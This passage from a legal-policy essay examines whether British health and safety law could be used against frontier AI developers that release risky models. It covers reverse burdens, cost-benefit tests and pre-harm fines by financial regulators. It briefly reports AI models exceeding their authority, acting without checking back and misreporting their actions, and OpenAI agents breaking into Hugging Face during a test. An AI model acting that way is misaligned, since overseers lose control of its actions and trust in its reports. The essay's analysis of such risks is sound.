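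Work began on 9 March. At 10.00 contractors found pure petrol in a vent pipe beside the clamp, which the managers had agreed would strongly suggest a leak. Digging started anyway at about midday. John Potts, the Exolum project manager on site, noticed the smell of fuel getting stronger and stopped the excavation about 60 centimetres above the clamp. At 13.18 he rang a superior to report that the ground had changed and that a leak was now very likely. The superior told him to carry on and see whether the clamp was leaking.

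The men continued by hand. When they uncovered the clamp, Potts filmed petrol "dripping like a fast dripping tap" from one corner. The seals had failed and two bolts were loose. At 14.30 the managers conferred again, and this time they declared an emergency and evacuated the workers. Half an hour later Exolum started replacing the petrol with diesel, and by the next morning it had cut the pressure to 5 bar.

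Nobody was hurt and nothing caught fire. HSE prosecuted Exolum under section 2 for exposing Potts and other employees to risk, and under section 3 for exposing the contractors. Both charges concerned the same risk, the escape of petrol under pressure when the workers dug up and exposed the clamp. In March 2023 a jury in Grimsby unanimously convicted the company on both charges.

### "A risk of a risk"

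Exolum's barrister, John Cooper KC, argued on appeal that the judge should have stopped the trial once the prosecution had finished its evidence. An English judge must do this if there is no evidence of the offence, or if the evidence is too weak for a properly directed jury to convict on it. Cooper said the workers had faced only "a risk of a risk", because the leak would endanger people only if it could produce a high-pressure jet or a cloud of vapour and something ignited it. The prosecution's evidence showed a slow drip and no ignition source.

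The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal against the conviction. Whether a risk exists is an objective question, so it did not matter that senior managers had expected to find nothing serious. They had also thought a leak was possible, since the digging was meant to look for one. Lady Justice Andrews wrote that "It was pure chance that the leak was not larger". A nearby flame would have increased the danger, but the court rejected the claim that there was no risk without one.

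Exolum had stronger evidence in a joint report by the expert witnesses, which said that, given the precautions and the actual leak, the people on site "were not exposed to a material risk of harm". Taken alone, that sentence denies what the prosecution had to prove. But when Mr Pittman, one of the prosecution's experts, was asked in cross-examination whether it meant that there had never been a risk, he answered "no, no, no". He explained that the sentence described the leak that the workers eventually found. Until they uncovered the pipe, nobody knew what sort of leak it was, and uncovering a failed seal could have made the petrol flow faster.

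The other prosecution expert, Dr Atkinson, told the jury that an escaping jet of petrol would have soaked anyone nearby and formed a highly ignitable vapour, and that a spark or a hot surface could have set off a fireball. Removing the sand over the pipe might have been enough to release the petrol. Atkinson accepted that he was not an expert in clamp seals, and Cooper complained that Atkinson's evidence was really about a hole with no clamp over it. The court still thought that a jury could properly convict on the two experts' evidence.

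HSE's barrister, James Puzey, also replied that Exolum's precautions on the day, which included gas monitors, had no bearing on whether the workers had been in danger. If the precautions were good enough for the leak Exolum found, he said, that might help to show that the company had done everything reasonably practicable, but that was for Exolum to prove.

Under *Chargot* an accident is evidence of a risk. A safe outcome is much weaker evidence that there was none. If digs like this one injured somebody one time in fifty, forty-nine out of fifty would still end safely. A jury could therefore infer very little from a single safe dig, whereas a single injury would show that the work was not harmless.

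HSE's evidence did several different jobs:

| Evidence | What it helped to prove |
|---|---|
| The diesel fountain of 2016 | Fuel escaping under pressure could cover a wide area |
| Exolum's policy on suspected leaks | The company knew which precautions to take |
| The managers' decision on 8 March | They considered those precautions and deliberately left them out |
| The contractor's risk assessment | Even a supervisor with little experience of this work could see the danger of an explosion |
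| Pure petrol in the vent pipe at 10.00 | A leak was likely before digging began, and Exolum missed a chance to think again |
| Potts's call at 13.18 | Exolum had a strong warning and told him to continue |
| Potts's video | The clamp really was leaking, though slowly |
| Pittman's and Atkinson's testimony | A worse leak could have followed, so the risk was material |
| Potts's account of who was on site | There were people close enough to be hurt |

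The last three items come close to proving the offence by themselves. Most of the others show how Exolum fell short, which is what Lord Hope's caveat calls for. HSE could point to a precaution, the company's own rule requiring it, and 13.18 as the latest time Exolum should have applied it. The Court of Appeal therefore did not have to decide whether a prosecutor could win without such detail. It cited that part of *Chargot* only in HSE's favour, for the point that the prosecution need not prove that a particular kind of leak would have injured someone.

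The court also did not have to consider a dig that found no leak. It described the dangerous activity as excavating a high-pressure pipeline that is suspected to be leaking petrol "and is, in fact," leaking it. The Science Museum's towers did contain legionella. In both cases there was a hazard but no injury. If Potts had found the clamp dry and sound, HSE could still have argued that digging towards a suspect clamp at full pressure risked the workers' lives. That argument has some force, because the risk would have been the same as far as anyone knew at the time. But Exolum would have replied that a sound pipe cannot soak anyone in petrol, and neither judgment settles who would be right.

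### Why the court reduced the fine

The trial judge fined Exolum £2.3 million, and the Court of Appeal cut this to £1.5 million. The reduction had more to do with how the fine was calculated than with any doubt about punishing a company for an injury that never happened.

Judges in these cases follow a guideline that grades the harm an offence risked. The trial judge found that Exolum's culpability was high and the likelihood of death or serious injury was medium. For a company in Exolum's size band, the guideline's starting point was then a fine of £1.1 million. He raised it to £2 million because six workers were at risk, took off £200,000 for mitigation, and added £500,000 because Exolum's turnover, which averaged £86 million a year, was well above the £50 million that part of the guideline is based on.

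The appeal judges kept his findings on culpability and risk. They thought that six workers justified an increase only to £1.5 million, and that the mitigation was worth about £500,000. Exolum had no previous convictions and a good safety record. It had reported the incident, as the law required, and cooperated with HSE. The judges called the episode an isolated misjudgement by an otherwise responsible company, and noted in the same sentence that fortunately nobody had been killed or seriously injured. The mitigation brought the figure down to around £1 million, and the judges then added back the £500,000 for turnover. Although the dig hurt nobody, Exolum still had to pay about 1.7% of a year's turnover, plus £227,000 in prosecution costs.

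### Could HSE prosecute an AI developer?

Section 3 applies to every employer, whatever its business, and not only to those running pipelines and building sites. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and several other frontier developers have offices there. As the Act is worded, such a company could owe a duty to anyone whose health or safety its British work puts at risk. Section 3 also has no equivalent of the 50-casualty threshold in California's SB 53, so putting one person at risk is enough.

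HSE's main policy statement on AI does not mention companies that develop general-purpose models. The statement, which covers HSE's regulatory remit and its plans for 2026/27, says that the 1974 Act applies whatever technology an employer uses. It gives HSE responsibility for AI that affects safety in the workplaces it covers, for AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery and products, and "where AI impacts on HSE's role to protect people and places". The last of these is vague enough to include a frontier developer. HSE described its role in the same three parts at the end of 2025. Its planned work includes pesticide sprayers that use AI to identify targets, and research on how relying on AI affects people's performance in hazardous industries. Whether section 3 applies to the developer of a general-purpose model is untested, though HSE intends to publish new guidance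 on how health and safety law applies to AI, which might clarify the matter.

HSE would also have to decide to prosecute. In its enforcement policy, *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, HSE acknowledges that the section is very broad and limits its use. It gives priority to major hazards, such as the nuclear industry and construction, and generally gives less to areas outside its main programmes. Where another authority regulates the same activity, HSE considers which of them has the better powers and knows more about the risk. A catastrophic risk would fit the emphasis on major hazards. But HSE's specialists know about subjects such as pressure vessels and scaffolding, and the government body that knows most about frontier models, the AI Security Institute, was set up to do research and testing and has no power to prosecute.

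A prosecution would also face legal difficulties. Section 3 protects health and safety, so it could cover an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers but not a theft of $1 billion from a bank. The Act also generally governs work done in Great Britain. If a company trained its model in California and ran it on servers in Virginia, HSE would have to link the risk to something the company did in Britain, such as a decision by its London staff to shorten a test.

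Many of the feared disasters also need a criminal to cause them. *Exolum* helps HSE only a little on this point. Thieves had made the hole in the pipe, and the company still had to protect people from the consequences, but by 2018 the thieves were long gone and the immediate danger came from Exolum's own excavation. With an AI model, the last act before the harm is the criminal's deliberate choice. A court might compare the developer to a quarry owner who leaves explosives unlocked and could hardly deny exposing the neighbours to a risk. Or it might decide that software that answers questions is too far removed from the eventual crime.

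Suppose that managers in a London office had made Pellworth's decision to cut the biologists' test from two weeks to four days. HSE's *Sample informations* gives standard wording for a section 3 charge, with blanks for the business activity and the risk. HSE could enter the release of a general-purpose model as the activity and the chance that a user would get workable help with a biological weapon as the risk. Pellworth's promise of two weeks' testing would serve the same purpose as Exolum's policy on suspected leaks. If the biologists had emailed on the fourth day to say that the model was starting to give useful answers, and a manager had told them to stop, HSE would have evidence similar to the 13.18 call.

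HSE would not yet have an equivalent of the drip in *Exolum*. It would need evidence that the model could provide the help the biologists were worried about, and the obvious way to get it would be to have experts finish the test. If they succeeded in extracting the advice, HSE would have a proven hazard, a skipped precaution and a warning that managers had ignored. If they failed, HSE would be asking a jury to convict on a reasonable suspicion that turned out to be wrong, which goes further than the *Science Museum* or *Exolum* cases.

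Even if the capability were proven, Pellworth would argue that the danger depended on someone having the skill, the materials and the wish to commit mass murder. HSE could reply that the Court of Appeal did not require an identifiable ignition source. The comparison is imperfect, because capable bioterrorists are much rarer than sparks and hot surfaces around an excavation. A jury would have to decide whether the risk was fanciful, probably after hearing experts who disagreed far more than the experts on petrol did.

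HSE can act more quickly by serving a prohibition notice than by prosecuting. Under section 22, an inspector can serve one without a judge's approval if they believe that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. If section 3 does reach frontier developers, an inspector could in theory use a notice to stop a release, a power that SB 53 doesn't give California's attorney general. The developer could appeal to an employment tribunal. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the tribunal can consider evidence gathered after a notice is served, and upheld the cancellation of a notice against Chevron. An inspector had judged the corroded stairways on an offshore platform unsafe, but later tests showed that the metal was strong enough. If Pellworth were served a notice, it could therefore complete the ten days of testing it had skipped and, if the results were good, use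 them to try to get the notice cancelled.

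## Who must prove that the developer could have done more?

Once a British prosecutor has proved that an employer exposed people to a material risk, the employer can still avoid conviction by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Section 40 of the 1974 Act creates this reverse burden, a rule that makes the defendant prove a point the accuser would normally have to prove. In February 1975 an MP asked the government to return the burden to prosecutors. Harold Walker, an employment minister, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable because their duty required it (Hansard, 1975).

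### Legal and evidential burdens

A defendant who carries a legal burden must prove the point on the balance of probabilities. A defendant who carries only an evidential burden doesn't have to prove anything, as Glover (2006) observes in *Sheldrake, Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof*, but must produce enough evidence for the judge to leave the point to the jury. The prosecutor must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

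Suppose HSE prosecutes Pellworth for skipping ten days of testing, and Pellworth calls one biologist, who testifies that the last ten days of such tests rarely reveal anything new. If Pellworth has only an evidential burden, that testimony is probably enough to meet it, and HSE must then make the jury sure that the biologist is wrong. If Pellworth has a legal burden, it must persuade the jury that the biologist is more likely right than wrong. A jury that can't decide whether the biologist is right must therefore acquit Pellworth if the burden is evidential and convict it if the burden is legal.

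Section 40 says that "it shall be for the accused to prove" the point, but Henderson Chambers' *The reverse burden of proof in health and safety prosecutions* (2021) notes that it doesn't specify which kind of burden applies. Defendants have twice asked the Court of Appeal to choose the lighter one.

### *R v Davies* and its approval in *Chargot*

David Davies, who ran a plant hire firm, told a self-employed subcontractor to go home for the day, then shouted to another worker to bring a digger to the workshop. The driver, who had a poor view behind him, reversed and crushed the subcontractor against a truck. Davies said that his shouted instructions and the digger's flashing lights should have alerted the man. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove he could not reasonably have done more. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him £15,000, according to CMS's *Health and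 Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*.

Davies appealed, arguing that section 40 conflicted with the presumption of innocence in Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights. Crown Court judges had disagreed about this. One, quoted in CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*, saw no "pressing social need" to reverse the normal rule.

In December 2002 Lord Justice Tuckey, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment, accepted that the objection was serious. The Act requires safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable", so if Davies had to prove that he could not reasonably have done more, a jury could convict him while doubting that he had broken the duty. But the European Court of Human Rights had allowed reverse burdens within reasonable limits in *Salabiaku v France* (1988). Tuckey therefore considered what the prosecutor must prove first, how hard the defendant's task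 is, and how serious a threat the law addresses.

He began by saying that the prosecutor must prove that the defendant owed a duty and failed to meet the safety standard. In a passage that *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* quotes, he said this proof "is not a formality" because either point may be in real dispute. The defendant's task should not be too hard, since the defendant knows what he did and why and may prove his case in any way he likes.

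Tuckey then reasoned that under an evidential burden, the trial would focus on what the regulator thought the defendant should have done, whereas Parliament had meant it to focus on what the defendant did or ought to have done. In complicated cases, which may be the most serious, the defendant might have the only relevant expertise, and the prosecutor could struggle to prove its case. Tuckey added that employers choose to go into business, usually for profit, and must accept the controls that come with it. Davies did not face prison, and Britain's rule was milder than it could have been, because European law allowed governments to hold employers responsible for every accident, including those caused by unforeseeable or exceptional events.

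In *Chargot* (2008), Lord Hope approved the decision, with a reservation about one paragraph. He compared employers with market traders who sell counterfeit goods. Traders can fairly be made to prove their innocence because they can check where their stock comes from, but a drug courier may not know what is in the bag. *Don't mention rights* (2008) quotes the comparison in full. By then Parliament had introduced prison sentences of up to two years for individuals, which removed one of Tuckey's reasons. Lord Hope still thought the burden proportionate.

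### The challenge in *R v AH Ltd*

In 2015 a nursing home resident died after hot bath water scalded her legs. Prosecutors charged the company that ran the home, AH Ltd, and one of its directors. They said the bath's safety valve was the wrong type, was defective and had never been serviced. Before the trial both defendants argued that *Davies* was wrong. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v AH Ltd* (2021) sets out their argument.

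Jamas Hodivala QC, for the company, argued that reasonable practicability is part of the offence. Parliament wrote a qualified duty rather than an absolute duty with a defence attached, so a company that did everything reasonably practicable has not breached its duty. Section 40 therefore, in his view, makes the accused disprove its own guilt. Hodivala said Tuckey had recognised this but then called the same point a "defence" when he weighed whether the burden was fair. A court can fairly make a trader prove what he knew about his stock, Hodivala argued, but whether a precaution was practicable is an objective question, and the defendant has no special access to the answer.

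Hodivala also denied that prosecutors needed the help. HSE has wide powers to investigate, and prosecutors already tell the jury which steps they think the employer should have taken. Both sides call experts on the question in nearly every trial. Since 1994 juries have been able to hold a defendant's silence against it, which they could not do when Parliament passed the Act. Road accidents injured 160,597 people in 2018, yet prosecutors must still prove every part of a dangerous driving charge. A director could now go to prison for two years even though the jury was not sure he was guilty.

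The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. It held that Lord Hope's approval of *Davies* bound it, and that this was a "short and simple" answer to the whole challenge. It also said the reverse burden was not disproportionate, but it did not address Hodivala's arguments one by one, which the Supreme Court could still do.

His point about what prosecutors already do is stronger when nobody has been hurt. Under Lord Hope's caveat in *Chargot*, the prosecutor then has to say what the employer got wrong, so the main issue at trial will be the regulator's view of the right precautions, whoever has the burden of proof. That leaves the employer's knowledge and expertise as the main justification for section 40 in a pre-harm case.

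### What does "reasonably practicable" mean?

The test of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a civil claim by the widow of a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine owner could omit a precaution only if it showed that the risk was insignificant compared with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. He added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident (quoted in Bampton, 2025), so the test applies equally when no accident happens.

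HSE mostly avoids the arithmetic by comparing an employer's precautions with recognised good practice. For new technologies that have no recognised good practice of their own, HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (the initials stand for "as low as reasonably practicable") tells inspectors to follow what good practice there is and then consider whether the employer could do more. If it could, the presumption is that it should. HSE says that spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, and that spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. But HSE doesn't say how likely the explosion is, and if it were unlikely enough, the second answer would not be obvious.

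Neither the courts nor HSE has fixed the point at which disproportion becomes gross. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis describe rules of thumb that its nuclear specialists used, which allowed for costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. A draft of HSE's advice to inspectors, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), describes a factor above ten as unlikely. In its example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 240, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Even with a factor of ten, the operator might have to spend no more than about £82,000 over the plant's 25-year life to remove that risk.

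The same method works for an AI model. Suppose a safeguard costs £20 million for one year and reduces by 90% the probability of an attack that would kill 1,000 people, but experts disagree about how likely the attack would be without the safeguard. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of one workplace death at £2.264 million in 2025 prices.

| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
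|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability without the safeguard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly probability with it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths averted | 9 | 0.09 |
| Value of averting them | £20.4 million | £204,000 |
| Cost divided by benefit | 0.98 | 98 |
| Reasonably practicable, with a factor of ten? | Yes | No |

On the higher estimate the safeguard pays for itself, and on the lower one it costs 98 times what it saves. With a factor of ten, the answer changes when the original probability is about 1 in 1,000. (If the £20 million bought ten years of protection, the ratio in the right-hand column would fall to about ten, which is borderline.)

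Suppose the jury finds both estimates equally believable. Under section 40, the developer must prove that the original probability was more likely than not below 1 in 1,000. It has not done so, and the jury must convict. If the prosecutor instead had to prove, on the same evidence, that the probability was higher, the jury would acquit. An American attorney general who had to prove the same point in a civil suit would also lose, because evenly balanced evidence does not meet the preponderance standard.

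HSE's draft advice would make it even harder for the developer to rely on the lower estimate. It warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that a cost-benefit result is not compelling unless it exceeds the disproportion factor by more than the possible error. A ratio of 98 is about ten times the disproportion factor of ten, but these experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, so the result would not be compelling.

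A prosecutor could also argue that the jury can average the two experts' estimates instead of choosing between them. The average is a probability of about 1 in 200, because the higher figure dominates. The safeguard would then be worth £10.3 million, about half its cost, and the developer would have to buy it at any factor above two. A careful company should reason this way if it has to decide before it knows which expert is right, and Asquith's rule about timing supports this approach. If courts accepted the argument, prosecutors would need the reverse burden less. But courts rarely handle probabilities so explicitly, and an average might not make a jury sure of anything.

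Section 40 also has no effect until the prosecutor has proved a material risk. If the experts disagree about whether the model can help an attacker at all, HSE may lose before the developer has to prove anything.

### Do the reasons in *Davies* fit AI developers?

Tuckey's point about choosing to go into business applies to frontier developers at least as well as to a plant hire firm. They choose to build models that they describe as potentially dangerous, and they expect to profit from them. Glover would go further and treat anyone who freely takes up a dangerous but lawful activity as having accepted a reverse burden in return for permission to do it. In Britain, though, nobody has told AI developers that the 1974 Act covers their models, so it is a stretch to say that they accepted its controls.

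The argument from knowledge only partly holds for AI. Pellworth knows what the missing tests would have cost, who was free to run them and why its managers stopped. But it doesn't know how many people want to commit mass murder with a pathogen, or how many of them would succeed with a model's help, and the calculation depends on those numbers. Mooney (2010) argued in *Regulatory Newsletter December 2010* that defendants have a stronger case for stopping a prosecution as an abuse of process when factors outside their control prevent them from meeting the burden. Pellworth would make much the same argument about the numbers it doesn't know.

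Who should have to prove this depends on why the developer doesn't know how dangerous its model is. Pellworth could have learned more about its model by letting the biologists finish, and a court could reasonably hold that ignorance against it. But testing could not have shown how many would-be bioterrorists there are in the world, and it is harder to justify convicting a company because nobody can count them. Still, a company that can't estimate a danger can choose not to release the model.

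Tuckey's best reason here is expertise. He had state-of-the-art technology in mind, and most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Prosecutors could still draw on some outside expertise, since the AI Security Institute tests such models and former employees can testify. But an outside expert can study a model's safeguards properly only with the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

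Tuckey's point about prison still holds for companies. But directors can now be jailed, so a court might find the reverse burden harder to justify if HSE prosecuted a director over a risk that experts disagreed about.

### Could the developer have waited?

When a developer is about to release a model, the precaution in dispute will often be delay. Companies may say that they can't wait while their competitors launch. On 28 September 2026, however, OpenAI said that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, put it. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of whether it stayed within its authority and whether it reported what it had done. Ray (2026)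 reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that it sometimes went beyond its instructions without checking back. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

This is good evidence that a leading developer can stop a launch at a few weeks' notice and survive, but it doesn't prove that the law requires every developer to do the same. HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce a standard merely because a few companies have adopted it, and it lets a company relax a standard that was stricter than the law. OpenAI also had bad test results and could keep selling the previous model while it worked on a replacement. A company with no earlier model to sell might lose far more by waiting.

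The cost of a delay is therefore a question of evidence, and HSE's draft advice has useful rules for measuring it. An operator may count production that it loses while installing a safety measure. If it produces the same amount later, it may count little more than the interest on the delayed income, as when oil stays in the ground while engineers repair a platform. Suppose that Pellworth expects to earn £1 million a day from its new model. A ten-day delay would cost it £10 million if those sales were lost, but only about £14,000 in interest, at 5% a year, if customers bought ten days later. Pellworth would reply that a model, unlike oil, goes out of date within months, and that customers who sign up with a competitor may stay there. That might be right, but under section 40 Pellworth would have to prove it, probably with its own sales forecasts.

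Under the draft, an operator that relies on lost production should also show that it could not have scheduled the work for a planned shutdown. Pellworth would similarly need to show that the biologists could not have started ten days earlier. Its claim that it could not wait would be much harder to believe if there were evidence that it had postponed earlier launches for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

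Pellworth might argue instead that waiting would have achieved nothing because a competitor was about to release an equally dangerous model. If so, the delay would have prevented few deaths, and even a small cost could look disproportionate. But section 3 concerns the risks from an employer's own business, and a court would probably be reluctant to excuse every company in a race because its competitors were racing too.

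### Reverse burdens outside Britain

The US Constitution probably allows civil laws to put the burden of proof on the developer. In *Lavine v. Milne* (1976), the Supreme Court said that, outside criminal law, which side bears that burden is normally not a constitutional issue. California already reverses the burden in some civil-penalty suits. Under Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, a business that knowingly exposes people to a chemical on the state's list of carcinogens must warn them, unless it can prove that a lifetime of such exposure would pose no significant risk. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500 a day, even if nobody has fallen ill. California could write a similar rule for AI developers, but it would be harder to apply, because the state publishes safe exposure levels for many chemicals and nobody has an equivalent for a model.

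Under US federal workplace safety law, the government bears this burden. It can fine an employer for a serious hazard before anyone is hurt, but since *National Realty v. OSHRC* (1973) it has had to specify what the employer should have done and show that those steps were feasible and likely to help. A regulator enforcing an American duty of care for AI would have to prove much the same things unless the statute provided otherwise.

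A reverse burden in a criminal law would be riskier. American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, though *Patterson v. New York* (1977) lets a legislature make the defendant prove a separate defence. A statute that copied the British wording would make reasonable practicability part of the duty itself, so Hodivala's argument might well succeed in an American court.

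In the EU, the presumption of innocence also protects companies that face competition fines, but it doesn't rule out every reverse burden. Under the regulation that governs such cases, the Commission has to prove that an agreement restricts competition, and a company that claims the agreement's benefits justify the restriction has to prove that they do.

The AI Act shifts only part of the burden of proof to the developer. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". A provider that refuses to sign the code therefore has to explain how it controls systemic risks. But the Commission must still prove fault before it can fine the provider. The courts would probably let the Commission hold a poor explanation against the provider, but would not let it impose a fine merely because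 the danger remained uncertain.

### Approval before release

A legislature could avoid much of this argument by requiring developers to demonstrate safety before they release a model, as Amodei's proposals partly would. Britain already does something similar for its most hazardous chemical sites. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, the operator sets out how severe and how likely its possible accidents are, and an HSE assessor checks whether the operator has shown that it has taken the necessary measures. The demonstration must be more rigorous where the danger is greater.

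Under such a system, doubt about a model delays its release but does not lead to a conviction. Pellworth would have to submit the results of all twelve evaluations and persuade an assessor that its safeguards were adequate. If it launched without permission, the regulator would need to prove only that fact, which is far easier than proving what a reasonable developer would have done. The system is also fairer to the company, which would know before the launch whether it had done enough.

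Deciding what the developer must demonstrate is difficult. If the law required proof that the yearly chance of an attack was below 1 in 1,000, a developer might be unable to provide it for any powerful model, and the approval requirement would then amount to a ban. A workable law would require something that tests can show, such as that skilled biologists could not extract working instructions from the model in two weeks. The regulator would also need enough experts to judge the evidence quickly. Officials may well be too cautious, because they will be blamed if they approve a model that causes a disaster, while few people notice the benefits lost when they refuse a safe one.

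Approval at release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. To prevent that, a law would have to require approval before a company trains a model or uses it internally, when there is less evidence to assess.

In Britain, a chemical operator whose safety report has satisfied HSE's assessor may still have to prove to a jury that it could not reasonably have done more. The operator still owes the general duties of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* after the assessment, and section 40 of the Act, which imposes this reverse burden, also applies, with modifications, to prosecutions under the major-hazard regulations.

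## How do financial and drug regulators punish failures that hurt no one?

In a British health and safety prosecution, the employer has to justify its precautions only once the prosecutor has persuaded a jury that a danger existed. Financial and drug regulators often don't have to prove danger. The law specifies which systems a bank or drug maker must run and which records it must keep, and the regulator has to prove only that the company failed to comply.

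### British banks with weak controls

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British financial firms behave. Principle 3 in its rulebook requires a firm to "take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively" and to have adequate systems for managing risk. A bank with poor controls breaches this duty even if no criminal exploits them. The FCA can fine the bank without going to court, and it publishes its reasons in a "final notice".

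In September 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Barclays £37.7 million over £16.5 billion of investments it held for clients, mostly its own subsidiaries and their customers. The FCA accepted in its *Final Notice* (2014) that there was "no actual loss". The clients would have suffered only if Barclays had become insolvent. They would then have had to wait for their assets, and perhaps lost some of them, while someone worked out who owned what, probably with a court's help.

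The evidence came from the bank's own files, or from gaps in them. Barclays had placed the investments in 95 accounts with outside custodians, but its ledgers didn't record that it held them, so it never checked its figures against the custodians'. More than half of the accounts holding subsidiaries' own assets had no written agreement until after September 2010, and eight accounts had wrong or misleading names. Barclays discovered the problem itself in 2011 and reported it promptly, but then took about eight months to find all the affected accounts. The FCA still fined Barclays, though it gave the bank credit because the subsidiaries had kept their own records throughout.

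The FCA did not have to estimate how likely Barclays was to fail, a question on which experts would have disagreed widely. The breaches ran from November 2007 to January 2012. Lehman Brothers collapsed during that period, and some of its London clients waited years to recover their assets. Client asset rules exist for such collapses, because by then it is too late to write the missing agreements.

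A year later the FCA fined Barclays £72 million over a £1.88 billion deal for some extremely rich clients. They were "politically exposed persons", people whose public positions, or whose relatives' positions, may make them vulnerable to corruption. *The FCA Barclays fine* (Hamblin, 2015) identifies the duty as Principle 2, which requires due skill, care and diligence. The FCA did not find that the deal involved financial crime, and it did not criticise the clients. Its case was that Barclays, not wanting to inconvenience these clients, had checked them less thoroughly than its own policies required for lower-risk customers. Barclays had also kept the records of its checks on paper, and few staff knew where they were. *Watchdog fines Barclays for cutting corners on financial crime checks* reports that Barclays had not spotted these failings itself and that, in the FCA's view, "very significant"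 harm could have followed if the money had been criminal.

Barclays had earned £52.3 million in revenue from the deal, and that amount made up most of the fine. A regulator can measure what a company gained even when there is no victim's loss to measure. For an AI developer that launched early, the equivalent would be its sales during the days it should have spent testing.

### Turning a vague duty into one that a regulator can count

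"Reasonable care" is as vague for banks as for anyone else, but the FCA made it more specific for Starling, an app-based bank. In 2021 the FCA was worried about Starling's defences against money laundering, so the bank agreed to a formal requirement, attached to its licence, not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved those defences. Twenty sub-requirements defined who counted as high-risk. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), Starling then opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 such customers. An outside consultancy found that nobody had told the engineers who had to change the bank's systems about the requirement.

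The FCA did not have to show that any of those customers had laundered money. It fined Starling £29 million for breaching the requirement and, under Principle 3, for poor sanctions checks. Since 2017 the bank's software had been comparing its customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people and organisations on the British sanctions list. The failure was not entirely harmless, because at least one person on the list had opened an account and a later review found potential sanctions breaches. But the notice's nine reasons for finding a breach of Principle 3 are all defects in how Starling assessed, tested or ran its checks, and they do not include that account. The FCA finished the case in 14 months, compared with an average of 42 months for cases it closed in 2023/24.

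The FCA fined Monzo, a similar bank, £21.1 million in July 2025 for the same combination of weak controls and a broken requirement. Monzo had stopped verifying addresses, and some customers had given theirs as Buckingham Palace or 10 Downing Street. In 2019, one of the bank's own compliance reports had called part of its approach a "regulatory breach". The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) also relies on a "Skilled Person", an independent expert whom the FCA can order a firm to appoint. The expert found that none of the 30 customer files it examined recorded why the customer wanted the account. It also disagreed with how Monzo had handled 14 of the 30 warnings about suspicious activity it reviewed. Some harm may have occurred here too, since outside data suggested that Monzo was receiving more than its share of fraudulent payments. The FCA said the fine was its tenth on a bank for financial crime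 controls in four years.

Actual crime makes such a case more vivid but doesn't change the duty. When the FCA fined Nationwide £44 million for weak controls, it cited a customer who had received more than £27 million in fraudulent Covid payments, according to CMS.

In all four Barclays, Starling and Monzo cases, the bank settled in return for a 30% discount on its fine rather than taking its case to an independent tribunal. No tribunal therefore tested the FCA's evidence, which makes the cases weaker guides to what a regulator must prove. A developer facing a similar fine over a disputed danger might be more inclined to contest it.

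### America's "unsafe or unsound" practices

American bank regulators can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", or not to start one. They can also use such a practice as grounds for ending the bank's deposit insurance. To impose a fine, they must show something more, such as that the practice was reckless and likely to cost the bank more than a minimal sum. Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound practice". In 1966 John Horne, who chaired the agency that regulated savings banks, told Congress that it covered conduct contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could result in abnormal risk or loss. Some courts have used his definition since.

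In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, proposed to narrow the definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice". Their final rule took effect on 2 November 2026. A practice now meets the definition only if it is imprudent and either has materially harmed the bank's finances or, if it continues, is "likely" to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund (OCC, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

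A regulator can therefore still act before any loss occurs, but it has to forecast one. The agencies refused to set a percentage for "likely" and did not require more than 50%, but they said the harm must be more than speculative or merely possible. Opponents objected that this would stop the agencies from dealing with low-probability, high-impact risks, and that it is often too late to prevent serious harm once it is likely.

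The agencies replied that examiners can use a milder measure, a "matter requiring attention", which requires a bank to correct a problem that could reasonably be expected to cause material harm under foreseeable conditions. The agencies believe this would have let examiners challenge Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 over its exposure to rising interest rates, before it collapsed in March 2023. But the measure carries no penalty, and under the new rule, ignoring it is not in itself an unsafe practice.

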